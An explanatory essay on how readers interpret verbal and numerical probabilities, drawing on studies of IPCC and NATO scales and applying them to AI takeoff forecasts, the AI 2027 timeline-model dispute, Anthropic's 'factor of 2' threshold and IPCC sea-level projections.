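Institutions usually print their definitions once, in a table or footnote, and expect readers to remember them throughout the report, but few readers look at them. In the 2014 study, people clicked the link to the table only one time in eight. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, 47% of those with a link opened the table at least once, and they did so for only about two of their eight sentences. Even these readers averaged an overlap of 44%, compared with 66% for people who saw the range in brackets.

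The problem persists even when people look at the definitions. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) first showed 1,202 American and Canadian participants NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. Participants then read an invented intelligence forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. Some saw the probability as a phrase, some as a phrase with its range, and some as the range alone.

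Only 40% of participants who had just seen the full definitions gave a best estimate inside NATO's range when they then read a phrase on its own. The median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, so the typical reader barely told them apart. Some participants instead saw the phrases listed in order without numbers. Their best estimates were not significantly worse, but their ranges matched NATO's somewhat less well.

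In this experiment, 37% of people who saw only phrases answered between 49% and 51%, compared with 9% in the combined format and 6% with numbers alone. An answer of 50% can mean that the person sees an even chance or that they have no idea. About 11% of those who saw only a phrase also gave 50% as both the lowest and the highest value the analyst could have meant, which is strange because a word as vague as "likely" should cover a range. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people don't translate such phrases into numbers at all. When the researchers left out everyone who had answered about 50%, the medians moved into NATO's ranges, though readings of the phrases were still closer to 50% than readings of numbers.

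The next table compares the formats across all five studies by the share of best estimates that fell inside the institution's range for the phrase.

| Study | Phrase alone | Phrase, definitions in a table | Combined format | Numbers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Illinois volunteers | 47%, with or without a table | – | 59% | – |
| 2012, United States | 21% | 19% | 30% | – |
| 2014, 24 countries | – | 27% | 40% | – |
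| 2019, US intelligence scale | 59% | 64% | 82% | – |
| 2021, NATO scale | – | 40% | 69% | 69% |

Percentages from different rows are hard to compare because the scales differ. For "very unlikely", an estimate can more easily fall within the American intelligence range of 5–20% than within the IPCC's 0–10%. Within each row, agreement is at least nine points higher with the combined format than with phrases alone. The table of definitions changes agreement by at most five points where a comparison group exists.

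### Whether to keep the words

Mandel and Irwin found in their experiment that numbers alone did as well as phrases combined with numbers, and they conclude that institutions could drop the phrases. They also warn that a reader may take the range in "likely (60–90%)" as the analyst's own uncertainty about this particular event, when it only defines the word. An analyst who is confident that the chance is 75% and one who can't narrow it down beyond 60–90% would both write "likely (60–90%)".

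Budescu wants to keep the phrases, partly because some people prefer words and others prefer numbers. To address the problem of the fixed range, he would let authors narrow it when the evidence allows, for instance by writing "likely (65–75%)". The 2009 experiment gives some support for this. Volunteers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves, on average 11 points wide for "very likely" instead of 23, so they had noticed the extra precision.

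There is less evidence for dropping the phrases than for adding numbers. Mandel and Irwin tested one scenario and two phrases, neither of them extreme. They do cite a supporting medical experiment, in which patients overestimated the risks of a cancer treatment more when a word such as "common" accompanied the figure. People with weaker number skills also have trouble with defined phrases, which some institutions defend as a help to such readers. In both the NATO experiment and the one by Wintle and colleagues, these readers' interpretations matched the official scale less closely.

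### Negative wording

"Unlikely" and "a small probability" can convey the same number but lead people to think about different things. Juanchich and colleagues found that people gave similar probabilities for the two kinds of phrase at the low end of the IPCC's scale. But people thought "unlikely" fit better with reasons why something would not happen, such as vegetation holding a slope in place, and less well with reasons why it would.

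The difference affected decisions in a game. Fifty-five participants, recruited through a university, played landslide experts and each decided 48 times whether to evacuate an area. They gained 20 points for a correct evacuation and lost 5 for a needless one. If they didn't evacuate, they lost 50 points if there was a landslide and none otherwise. With these payoffs, evacuating gives the higher expected score whenever the chance of a landslide exceeds about 7%.

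The participants evacuated more often when the forecast used "a small probability" than when it used the IPCC's "unlikely". With "a small probability", they failed to evacuate before a landslide in 6% of decisions, compared with 11% with "unlikely", but ordered needless evacuations in 31%, compared with 17%. They made more mistakes in total and still earned more points, because failing to evacuate before a landslide lost more points than evacuating needlessly. If the penalty for needless evacuations had been larger, "unlikely" might have served them better.

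*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight further experiments with 4,150 participants. In one, 481 British residents looked at a graph of the sea-level rise that various climate models projected, then chose an amount to complete a sentence. When the sentence called the rise "unlikely", 60% chose an amount that no model had projected, compared with 11% when it described the rise as "a small possibility". Yet participants gave the two phrases similar probabilities on average, 24% for "unlikely" and 19% for "a small possibility".

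Another of the experiments asked 802 people how many out of 100 scientists would agree with a forecast about global warming of 3 °C.

| The forecast | Average number of scientists expected to agree |
|---|---|
| Unlikely to reach 3 °C | 42 |
| A small probability of reaching 3 °C | 59 |
| A 10–33% probability of reaching 3 °C | 62 |
| Likely not to reach 3 °C | 40 |

The numerical range had a similar effect to the positive wording. Calling the opposite outcome "likely" instead didn't help. The wording made no detectable difference to how worried people were in this experiment, although it did in a later one. The effect on perceived agreement was small or absent when the forecast was higher than people already expected.

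A forecaster who puts the chance of a takeoff in under six months at 20% could fairly call it "unlikely". Going by the sea-level experiment, many readers would then picture something outside the range the models produce, even though one run in five might show it. But a takeoff that short may also be faster than most people expect, and for climate, the wording mattered least when outcomes exceeded expectations. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

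### Severity and base rates

Readers also interpret a phrase differently depending on the event, partly because they consider the base rate, their sense of how often events of that kind happen. Juanchich and colleagues give the example of someone who hears that rain is "unlikely" and takes an umbrella in London but not in Madrid. This can be sensible, because a vague word lets readers use what else they know. It becomes a problem when the author has already accounted for the base rate and means a particular probability.

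How readers interpret a probability phrase also depends on the severity of the event. Wintle and colleagues note that the same phrase can mean different things when describing the chance of infection and the chance of death. According to Budescu and colleagues, Patt and Schrag found that senders and receivers interpret probability words differently and that their interpretations shift with severity. Patt and Schrag speculated that the public might therefore underestimate the IPCC's probabilities. This could happen, for example, if readers suspect that people who warn of disasters use stronger words than the odds justify, and so assume a lower probability.

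These effects don't always appear. Mandel and Irwin described the same outcome to some participants as half the civilians surviving and to others as half of them dying, but the wording didn't affect their readings. The Illinois volunteers mostly gave similar numbers for sentences that used the same phrase. One exception was "likely", which they read as higher in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than in one about a sea-level rise of 4 metres. Budescu and his co-authors suggest that the vagueness of "extreme" caused the difference, but they add that the sentences differed in other ways too.

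### Readings by the IPCC's own authors

People who are familiar with an official scale may not read it as written. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed scientists working on the IPCC's sixth round of assessments. Of the experts contacted, 346 opened the survey, though many skipped questions. The experts gave a probability range for "likely" and for "very unlikely", each combined with high or medium confidence.

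| Phrase and confidence level | Ranges that fell within the official one |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

This test is stricter than most above because an expert's whole range had to fit within the IPCC's. An expert who answered 60–80% for "likely" would fail even though the middle of her range is 70%. But strictness doesn't explain why agreement fell by more than half when the confidence level dropped from high to medium. The IPCC's range for "likely" is the same at every confidence level, yet the experts gave wider ranges that were closer to 50% when confidence was medium.

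The IPCC keeps its likelihood and confidence scales separate, but these experts partly merged them. This was reasonable, because if the evidence behind a probability is only moderately good, the true chance may lie outside the stated range. Someone who reads "likely, medium confidence" in a takeoff forecast may also merge the two and come away with a lower probability than the forecaster meant.

### The takeoff sentence

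The average reading of "likely" varied widely between experiments. It was about 50% for Mandel and Irwin's participants, 54% in the American survey, 67% among the Illinois volunteers and 73% for the intelligence sentences. Some of these figures are medians and others are means, and the experiments used different definitions and sentences. The averages give a rough idea of how an audience might interpret "SAR will likely arrive in 2027", but they don't show how much individual readers differ.

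Readers also can't tell from the word "likely" how far forecasters disagree. If the AI Futures Project means 55% by "likely", it nearly agrees with Mowshowitz, whose figure is somewhat below 50%, but if it means 85%, they disagree widely. A reader who takes "likely" as 70% would overestimate the group's confidence in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

Putting a number beside the word, as in "likely (about 60%)", would remove most of this doubt. This combined format worked with climate and intelligence sentences, in many languages and with three different scales. None of the experiments used sentences about AI, but it would be surprising if the format failed there. It is harder to predict how much misreading would remain, since agreement in the combined format ranged from 30% to 82% between studies.

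Other features of the sentence raise questions that the experiments didn't test.

- **The date.** Most of the sentences in these experiments concerned whether something would happen or had happened, rather than when. "Likely in 2027" could mean that SAR will probably arrive during that year, that it will probably arrive by the end of it, or that 2027 is the most probable single year. The last could be true even if 2027 had only a 30% chance and the other years had less.
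- **The event.** People could disagree about whether SAR has arrived, since the test is which workforce a company would prefer. If vagueness did raise the reading of "likely" for extreme nights, it might do so here.
- **The base rate.** No SAR has ever arrived, so readers have no record to consult. Some may think of how often bold predictions about technology come true and lower their estimate. Others may think of how quickly AI has improved since 2025 and raise it.
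- **The severity.** Many people associate SAR with extreme consequences, including catastrophe. Researchers haven't established whether that would lead readers to take "likely" more seriously or to suspect exaggeration.

The readers would also differ from the participants in these experiments, most of whom were members of the public or students. Officials who read forecasts for a living might interpret the terms more accurately, but Kause and colleagues' results suggest they would still make mistakes, since even the people who write the IPCC's reports often departed from its scale.

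The researchers also mostly asked readers what the writer meant, not what the readers themselves believed. Someone could read "SAR will likely arrive in 2027 (about 60%)", understand what the forecaster thinks, and still put the chance at 5%. The researchers would count that person as having understood the forecast correctly.

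## When is a number more precise than the evidence allows?

A forecaster who puts a number beside the word "likely" has to decide how precise to make it. If her best guess is 57%, she could write "57%", "about 60%" or "50–70%". Forecasters disagree about which is most honest.

METR tracks AI progress partly by "time horizon", the amount of human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The researcher who explained the figure had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. On its own, "4 hours 49 minutes" would be false precision. Giving the interval does far more to prevent a misunderstanding than rounding to "about 5 hours", which changes the estimate by only 4% and doesn't show readers that the top of the interval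 is eleven times the bottom.

### What rounding costs

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether exact percentages contain useful information. They took 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics and replaced the percentages with coarser categories, like those that common verbal expressions represent. Some came from scales recommended to intelligence analysts. The coarser forecasts were consistently less accurate.

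Forecasting researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is p and the forecaster reports q, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for reporting the wrong number. Rounding 37% to 40% adds 0.0009 to an expected score of about 0.233, which is hard to notice. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so it is much larger for coarse categories than for fine ones. If forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, replacing each with the middle of its category adds 0.0008 on average with ten equal categories, 0.0017 with seven and 0.0093 with three.

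The formula assumes that the forecaster's 37% was right. Real forecasters make errors, which can hide any benefit from the last digit. In the tournament, even mediocre forecasters did significantly worse when researchers sorted their answers into seven categories. Rounding to the nearest ten percentage points significantly reduced accuracy only for the best forecasters, known as superforecasters, and rounding to the nearest five didn't measurably reduce even theirs. The finer digits may still have held a little information, since the loss from rounding may have been too small to detect.

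Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which is interested in forecasts of mass killing, that worries about false precision can be real. But she objected that coarse categories discard the beliefs of the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman added that precision helped especially with very rare events. Small differences between low probabilities can matter a great deal. In the landslide game from the previous section, evacuating was worthwhile if the chance of a landslide was above about 7%. A player should therefore stay at 6% and evacuate at 9%, yet both chances round to 10%, and the IPCC would call both "very unlikely".

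Leaving out numbers can be worse than giving overly precise ones. Friedman and colleagues describe a general who helped review the plan for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had said had a "fair" chance of success. In 1977 he was still troubled that he hadn't insisted on figures, because he thought others had misread "fair".

These results support using exact numbers for questions like those in the tournament, where researchers could score forecasts against known answers. Nobody can yet run the same test on takeoff forecasts, so it isn't known whether the difference between 37% and 40% is meaningful for them.

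### Exact estimates with stated resilience

Some forecasters, many of them in the effective altruism community, would give the 37% anyway. They argue that rounding communicates doubt poorly, since readers can't tell whether "40%" is a rough guess or a considered judgment that happens to be round. "Roughly 40%" hardly helps, because readers still don't know how rough the estimate is. Rounding also causes errors in later calculations. Someone who rounds a 12% risk to 10% and multiplies it by the number of lives at stake will underestimate the expected deaths by a sixth.

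One solution is to state the best estimate exactly and give its resilience separately. Resilience is how little an estimate is expected to change with more evidence or thought. Someone might give a 50% chance that a coin will land heads, and also a 50% chance that it is before noon in a town she has never heard of. The coin estimate is resilient, but looking up the time there would move the other estimate almost to 0% or 100%.

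Ellsberg's urns differ in the same way. Suppose a forecaster treats every possible mix of balls in the second urn as equally likely. If she draws a red ball and puts it back, her probability of red on the next draw rises from 50% to 67%. For the first urn, which she knows to be half red, it stays at 50%. She can distinguish the two 50% forecasts by reporting how far a single draw would move each of them.

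A forecaster can state how resilient her estimate is by predicting how much further work would change it: "12%, but after another five hours on this I'd expect to have moved by about 6 points." She doesn't need to know which way it would move. If she expects more work to raise the estimate on balance, she should raise it now. She can also guess what a better judge would say: "12%, and I'm 95% sure that a group of excellent forecasters would say something between 0% and 45%."

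Readers can check a statement of how far a forecast is likely to move (its resilience) much sooner than the forecast itself. If the AI Futures Project had said in August 2026 how far it expected its timelines to move within three months, readers could have compared that with the sharp change it made in November. The main drawback is that these statements make sentences long and clumsy, so writers addressing the public may prefer a simple range.

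### Ranges of probabilities

Other people think that an exact estimate can be wrong in principle, however carefully the forecaster qualifies it. One critic made this case in an online exchange with the AI 2027 team. Suppose someone choosing the median for a quantity in a model feels that 40 is about right, then considers 50 and finds no reason to prefer either. The critic's advice was to keep both, and everything in between, instead of picking one. This approach still rules out some numbers. For example, the critic thought AI was plainly moving too fast for 2060 to be a reasonable median date for AGI.

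A forecast of this kind uses imprecise probabilities, meaning a set of probability distributions (such as those enclosed by a p-box) instead of a single one. Imprecision is different from a wide distribution. A forecaster who says that takeoff has an 80% chance of lasting between three months and ten years, with a median of 14 months, is very uncertain but precise. An imprecise forecaster might say that the median itself is somewhere between 8 months and 3 years, and that she has no grounds for narrowing that range.

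The argument for imprecision about AI is that modellers have to set several important parameters by intuition, which is only as reliable as the experience that trained it. Tournament forecasters learn from hundreds of resolved questions, but people who forecast superintelligence get little feedback, and they continue to disagree after hearing each other's reasons. The tournament results show that people can be precise to some degree about some subjects, but not how precise they can be about AI.

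Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, agreed that nobody can estimate the parameters precisely and expected much of the disagreement to last. But he thought publishing numbers made the group's reasoning more transparent than a description without a model would have. The critic replied that an imprecise forecast can also be quantitative, and that a precise one is misleading if the forecaster doesn't believe in its precision. Another participant objected that a range of probabilities isn't a probability, and that the critic was really declining to state a median. The participant added that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unprecedented events, though AI may be the most unprecedented yet.

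A forecast given as a range can fail to settle a decision. If the chance of a landslide is between 4% and 15%, and evacuating is worthwhile at 15% but not at 4%, the decision-maker needs another rule, such as giving extra weight to the worst case. A defender of ranges can answer that the evidence doesn't settle the decision, and that picking 6% or 8% only hides this.

The ends of the range are also hard to justify. Someone who can't choose between 40 and 50 may find it just as hard to say why her range stops at 55 and not 60. The critic admitted having no exact rule for this. Making the range as wide as possible doesn't help. If a forecaster allows every conceivable starting opinion about the second urn, however resistant to evidence, drawing a red ball barely narrows her range, because some of those opinions hardly change. To learn anything, she has to rule out some opinions at the start,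 and she needs a reason for doing so.

Both sides want readers to learn a value and how firm it is, but they disagree about whether the middle of the range deserves special status. It often does when a forecaster reports her own opinion, and an exact figure with its resilience preserves more of what she thinks. But when she reports the state of the evidence on takeoff, a central figure can hide the reason for the disagreement. Readers learn more from Kokotajlo's takeoff of 1 year and the 1.75 years that his co-author's setting for research taste produces, each given with its assumption, than they would from an average of 1.4 years.

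### How readers judge exact figures and intervals

Readers often take exactness as a sign of knowledge, because they associate numbers with measurement and calculation. In 1990 the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen found that people rated a precise estimate as more believable than a vaguer one whose range contained it. That judgment is mistaken, since the vaguer estimate is true whenever the precise one is. Yet when Teigen asked other participants which statement they would be more sceptical about, they also picked the precise one. An exact figure can evidently attract both belief and suspicion, depending on the question readers have in mind.

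People expect precision in medicine but not in political forecasting, and they may trust an exact prediction less when outcomes vary a lot. Joslyn and LeClerc, for example, found that people trusted single-value weather and climate forecasts less than forecasts with an interval. Takeoff is probably more like politics than medicine in this respect, but no one seems to have tested this.

Readers can also misunderstand how the width of an interval relates to its probability. For the same forecast, a wider interval is more likely to contain the answer. If a bell-shaped forecast gives a 60% chance that takeoff lasts 4 to 8 months, it gives roughly a 90% chance that takeoff lasts 2 to 10 months. In a 2017 study by Løhre and Teigen, some people understood this, but those with weaker number skills thought that narrow intervals went with high probabilities.

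Løhre and colleagues later asked people about projections of global warming. Participants generally thought wide intervals conveyed more uncertainty and were less informative, but most also judged them more certain to be correct. A forecaster who widens her interval to be safe may therefore seem less knowledgeable to the same readers who think she is more likely to be right.

People make a similar mistake when they produce intervals themselves. Teigen and Jørgensen asked software developers to estimate how long tasks would take, giving ranges they were 90%, 75% or 50% confident in. The ranges were equally wide at all three levels. An intuitive takeoff interval may have the same problem, so the "90%" attached to it could mean very little.

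Readers also tend to treat every value inside an interval as equally likely, and to judge the forecast by whether the outcome falls inside it. If a forecaster gives "6 months to 4 years", readers may call the forecast right if takeoff lasts exactly 4 years and wrong if it lasts 4 years and 2 months, even if the forecaster considered the two almost equally likely. Stating the most likely value would correct the first misreading. The second is harder to prevent, but it helps to say that takeoff could be shorter or longer than the interval.

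Exact figures may mislead the people who estimate them more than the people who read them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested the common worry that numbers make decision makers overconfident. In survey experiments, national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more open to gathering further information, than those who received words. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the less accurate.

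### The dispute over AI 2027's timeline models

AI 2027 came with simulation models to explain its forecast that superhuman AI coders could arrive so soon. The blogger and computational physicist titotal examined the models' code, which was only about 300 lines long, and argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that the models made guesswork look like measurement. The critique mainly targeted the assumption that growth in AI's time horizon might be superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

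Such an assumption can greatly change a forecast. If the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit within 60 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite at that point.

| Doublings needed | Months if every doubling takes 6 months | Months if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 72 | 43 |
| 22 | 132 | 54 |

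The second row describes an AI that starts about 1,000 times further from the goal. This delays success by five years if growth is steady, but by only eleven months if each doubling takes less time than the last. A forecaster who assumes shrinking doubling times could therefore be badly wrong about what AI can do today and still get nearly the same date.

Another critic experimented with the code and reported a similar result. This critic thought two assumptions determined AI 2027's headline result: the superexponential trend and a separate speed-up from AI helping with research. Current abilities and the supply of computing power made no meaningful difference. The critic thought AI 2027 should have put those two assumptions first, instead of leaving them to the appendices, and published tests of how the forecast changed without them. The forecast was also accused of double counting, because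 evidence that time horizons were growing faster seemed to support both assumptions. Lifland answered that the two were distinct, since the trend could bend upward even if AI did not speed up research.

The authors defended the models as the "least bad" available. They had wanted to justify their timelines in limited time, and publishing the models let people such as titotal find the faults. Lifland thought that a more rigorous model would have taken much longer and reached similar conclusions about how plausible 2027 was. He also pointed out that they weren't claiming certainty, since their simulations left a 10% chance of superintelligence arriving after 2100. This is a better response to the charge of overconfidence than to the charge of false precision, because the centre of a wide distribution can still be based on a guess.

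Lifland had checked titotal's article before publication and had already updated the model. According to titotal, the update answered some of the objections, but most still stood. Other commentators disagreed about how much this mattered. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a model should have to match past data, and argues that titotal was too strict in several places. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the critique. Its author had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the simulation, which readers can do only if the modellers publish their code.

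titotal acknowledged that none of the authors had 2027 as their median year, and objected most to "people taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". A simulation makes this easy to do. If a modeller guesses her parameters and runs the model 10,000 times, the random error in a 50% result is only about half a percentage point, and the graph comes out smooth. The smoothness reflects the number of runs and would look just as good if the guesses were terrible.

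The complaint is about how well the evidence supported the numbers, and it doesn't imply that the dates were too early. In November 2026 Mowshowitz judged that the acceleration at Anthropic was several months ahead of AI 2027's timeline. One success doesn't show that the model was sound, but anyone who took its weaknesses as a reason to expect slow progress would have been badly surprised.

### The "factor of 2"

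Rounding matters most when a company has promised to act at a particular number. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its safety policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at a doubled pace. As Cotra describes the policy, the company can meet the threshold by expecting that pace before observing it, but the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

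A private version of the same report was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

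All of the following are accurate descriptions of 1.97, but they suggest different things about the threshold.

| Wording | What a reader would probably conclude |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Anthropic hasn't reached the threshold |
| 1.97 | Anthropic is just short of it, and can measure the gap |
| 2, to the nearest whole number | Anthropic has reached it |
| Roughly 2 | Anthropic may be on either side of it |

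The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than any plausible error in the measurement. Suppose the 95% interval around 1.97 ran from 1.5 to 2.6, somewhat narrower than the one METR later gave for Anthropic's capabilities index. If the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by any given proportion, the chance that the true factor is above 2 would be about 46%. Halving the errors would lower that chance only to about 41%. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which would reduce these figures further but not make them negligible. "Not yet by a factor of 2" correctly describes the central estimate but omits the substantial chance that the true factor was above 2.

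The estimate was also sensitive to new data. Mowshowitz notes that one published figure for the acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once it included Anthropic's recent internal models. If adding a few models can move the estimate by about 0.2, a gap of 0.03 can't show which side of 2 the company is on.

Few readers saw any of this in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* repeated the company's statement, as given in the public report, that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It was November before METR published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July. Cotra thought the company had also already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met that threshold.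 It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

Thresholds stated in words have the same problem. The Next Web reports that in the same period Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Outsiders would find it even harder to tell when a model had crossed either threshold. With a number, METR could at least calculate how close the company was and object to the wording.

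A company could keep the number and also specify what probability of exceeding it triggers the policy. For example, if Anthropic's policy applied whenever the chance of exceeding a factor of 2 was above 25%, its staff would have had to estimate and publish that chance, and it would not have mattered whether they rounded 1.97 up or down.

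## How did climate assessments present disputed sea-level projections?

The IPCC has reported a much wider disagreement than the one over Anthropic's "factor of 2". Since 1990 it has published projections of sea-level rise while glaciologists argued about whether part of the Antarctic ice sheet could collapse within a century. It changed how it presented the dispute several times, and planners in many countries used the projections. Kopp and colleagues trace this history up to 2021. Many of them helped write the IPCC's 2021 chapter on sea level, so they are partly judging their own work.

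### Whether Antarctic ice could collapse quickly

The West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests largely on bedrock far below sea level. Its complete collapse would raise the seas by more than 3 metres, according to the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration's *Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier and sea-level rise* (2025).

Carbon Brief's *The challenges in projecting future global sea levels* (2026) describes how glaciers slide from the interior to the coast and out along the seabed to the grounding line, where the ice begins to float. The floating ice, called an ice shelf, wedges between headlands and against rises in the seabed, which slows the glaciers behind it. When the Larsen B ice shelf collapsed in 2002, the glaciers it had held back sped up.

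In much of West Antarctica the bed gets deeper inland, so a grounding line that retreats reaches thicker ice, which flows out faster and could cause further retreat. Glaciologists call this marine ice sheet instability.

A faster runaway retreat might begin at ice cliffs. If an ice shelf breaks away, it can expose a cliff more than 100 metres tall. A cliff above some height cannot support its own weight and collapses. If the ice behind it is thicker, the next cliff is taller and collapses too. This process is called marine ice cliff instability, and nobody has directly observed it.

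Projections of sea-level rise from Antarctica differ partly because only some models include the collapse of ice cliffs. *The Ronne Ice Shelf survived the last interglacial* reports that, under very high emissions, most models project a rise of a few tens of centimetres by 2200, but one that includes cliff collapse projects 5 metres. That model also assumed strong ocean warming, so cliff collapse may not account for the whole difference.

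Modellers who include ice cliffs must also choose the height at which the cliffs fail. *Modeling ice cliff stability using a new Mohr-Coulomb-based phase field fracture model* (2025) cites estimates from about 100 to 285 metres, depending on the strength of the ice and whether it has crevasses. Even models without cliffs differ in their physics, starting conditions and resolution, and *Neural posterior inference with state-space models for calibrating ice sheet simulators* (2025) gives these differences as the main reasons for the spread in their projections.

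Like the dispute over AI takeoff, the one over sea-level rise is largely about speed, and the past doesn't settle it. About three million years ago, when the climate was up to 3 °C warmer than now, the sea stood 5 to 20 metres higher. But geologists can't say precisely how long the ice took to melt, according to the glaciologist Rob DeConto, who helped develop the model that gives 5 metres and was interviewed in *Figuring out the most realistic projections for sea-level rise* (Drollette, 2024).

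### The reports from 1990 to 2007

In its first three reports, the IPCC left rapid ice loss out of its projection tables. In the text, it called a large Antarctic contribution within the century "unlikely" in 1990, gave it a "low" likelihood in 1995 and called it "very unlikely" in 2001. The IPCC made the 1995 judgment even though it admitted that it didn't know enough about the conditions for a collapse to quantify the risk properly.

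Kopp and colleagues observe that these reports treated collapse as a low-probability event rather than an ambiguous one. The difference matters because a planner can reasonably ignore an event that is forecast to be unlikely. The glaciologist John Mercer had been more careful in 1978. He warned of a "threat of disaster" from West Antarctica, but said there was no way to know whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

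By 2007, scientists had observed changes in the ice sheets that their models couldn't explain. The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, published that year, concluded that scientists could not assess how likely the flow of ice into the sea was to speed up, slow down or stay the same. It therefore gave no best estimate or "likely" range for sea-level rise. Instead, it gave the 5th to 95th percentiles of the model results and noted in the heading that these excluded "future rapid dynamical changes" in ice flow.

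The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report estimated that faster ice flow might add up to 0.17 metres to sea level by the end of the century under the highest emissions, but it didn't include this in its projected totals. A planner who wanted a total that included faster ice flow had to add the two figures.

Some commentators called it courageous to withhold a likely range that the science couldn't support. Others objected that it was hard to tell what the published ranges covered, because they included some ice-sheet processes and left out others. Kopp and colleagues think some users may have planned from the published ranges alone, though they don't say how many. British and Dutch experts, however, accounted for the extra ice flow and compared it with their own high-end scenarios.

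### The "likely" range of 2013

In 2013 the IPCC went back to giving a likely range, which for high emissions was 0.52–0.98 metres by 2100, according to *Sea-level projections, adaptation planning, and actionable science* (Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison, 2025). The IPCC added in the text that a collapse of the Antarctic ice resting below sea level could push the total substantially above the range, and that it had medium confidence that the extra rise this century would not exceed "several tenths of a meter".

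The range was easy to misread. It ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the model results, which would normally mean a 90% chance that the outcome falls inside it. The authors called it only "likely", explaining in a footnote that other evidence about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide suggested 90% was too high. The IPCC officially defines "likely" as 66–100%, but the sea-level authors later clarified in a letter to *Science* that they had meant about 66%, with "roughly a one-third probability" of an outcome outside the range.

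Kopp and colleagues checked how eight national and regional assessments had used these projections.

| Assessment | Had an IPCC author | Probability given to the likely range | Treatment of Antarctic collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2014 | No | 90% | Cited the caveat and added a high-end scenario |
| North Carolina, 2015 | No | 90% | None |
| Louisiana, 2017 | No | 66–100% | Used other sources |
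| Connecticut, 2019 | No | 90% | Used other sources |
| Netherlands, 2014 | Yes | 90% | Used other sources |
| Norway, 2015 | Yes | 66–100% | Cited the caveat and estimated high-end outcomes |
| Singapore, 2015 | Yes | 66–100% | Cited the caveat and added a high-end scenario |
| United Kingdom, 2018 | Yes | 66% | Cited the caveat and illustrated it in an appendix |

Kopp and colleagues report in their main text that, of five assessments without an IPCC author, four took the range to have a 90% probability, one used the official 66–100%, and none read it as its authors intended. The five seem to include the Netherlands, although the supplementary table lists its assessment as having an IPCC author. Without it, three of the remaining four misread the range as having a 90% probability. The sample is tiny either way, but the readers were specialists preparing official advice, and only the British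 ones understood the range as its authors did.

Reading the likely range as a 90% range makes high outcomes seem much less probable than the IPCC meant. If the likely range has a 66% probability and the rest is split evenly above and below it, there is a 17% chance that the sea will rise by more than 0.98 metres. The 90% reading puts that chance at 5%. If the distribution is bell-shaped, an engineer who wants a sea wall with only a 5% chance of proving too low should plan for a rise of about 1.15 metres, but the 90% reading would lead her to plan for 0.98.

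The evidence that the caveat failed is weaker. Four of the five assessments considered an Antarctic collapse, although only Canada's cited the IPCC's warning as a reason. Kopp and colleagues conclude that most of the experts already knew the danger mattered, often from other sources. Readers with less expertise might not have known this.

### How caveats drop out on the way to planners

Sea-level projections usually get simpler at each stage between research and planning, because a sea wall has to be built to a specific height. Researchers publish many different results, the IPCC combines them into one set of projections, and national or state panels adapt these to their own coasts. Officials then choose a few figures for building codes and flood defences.

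Tables and figures survive this process better than text because authors and reviewers give them more attention during drafting and others reproduce them afterwards. When California officials wrote their 2018 guidance, for example, they copied the table of projections from the state's scientific assessment and drew boxes around the columns that planners should use.

The IPCC printed its 2013 caveat with its main tables as well as in the text, but it was a sentence without its own row or column of totals. Copying the numbers in the tables was much easier than using the caveat, which required a planner to decide how many tenths of a metre "several" meant, add them to the range and work out the probability of the new total.

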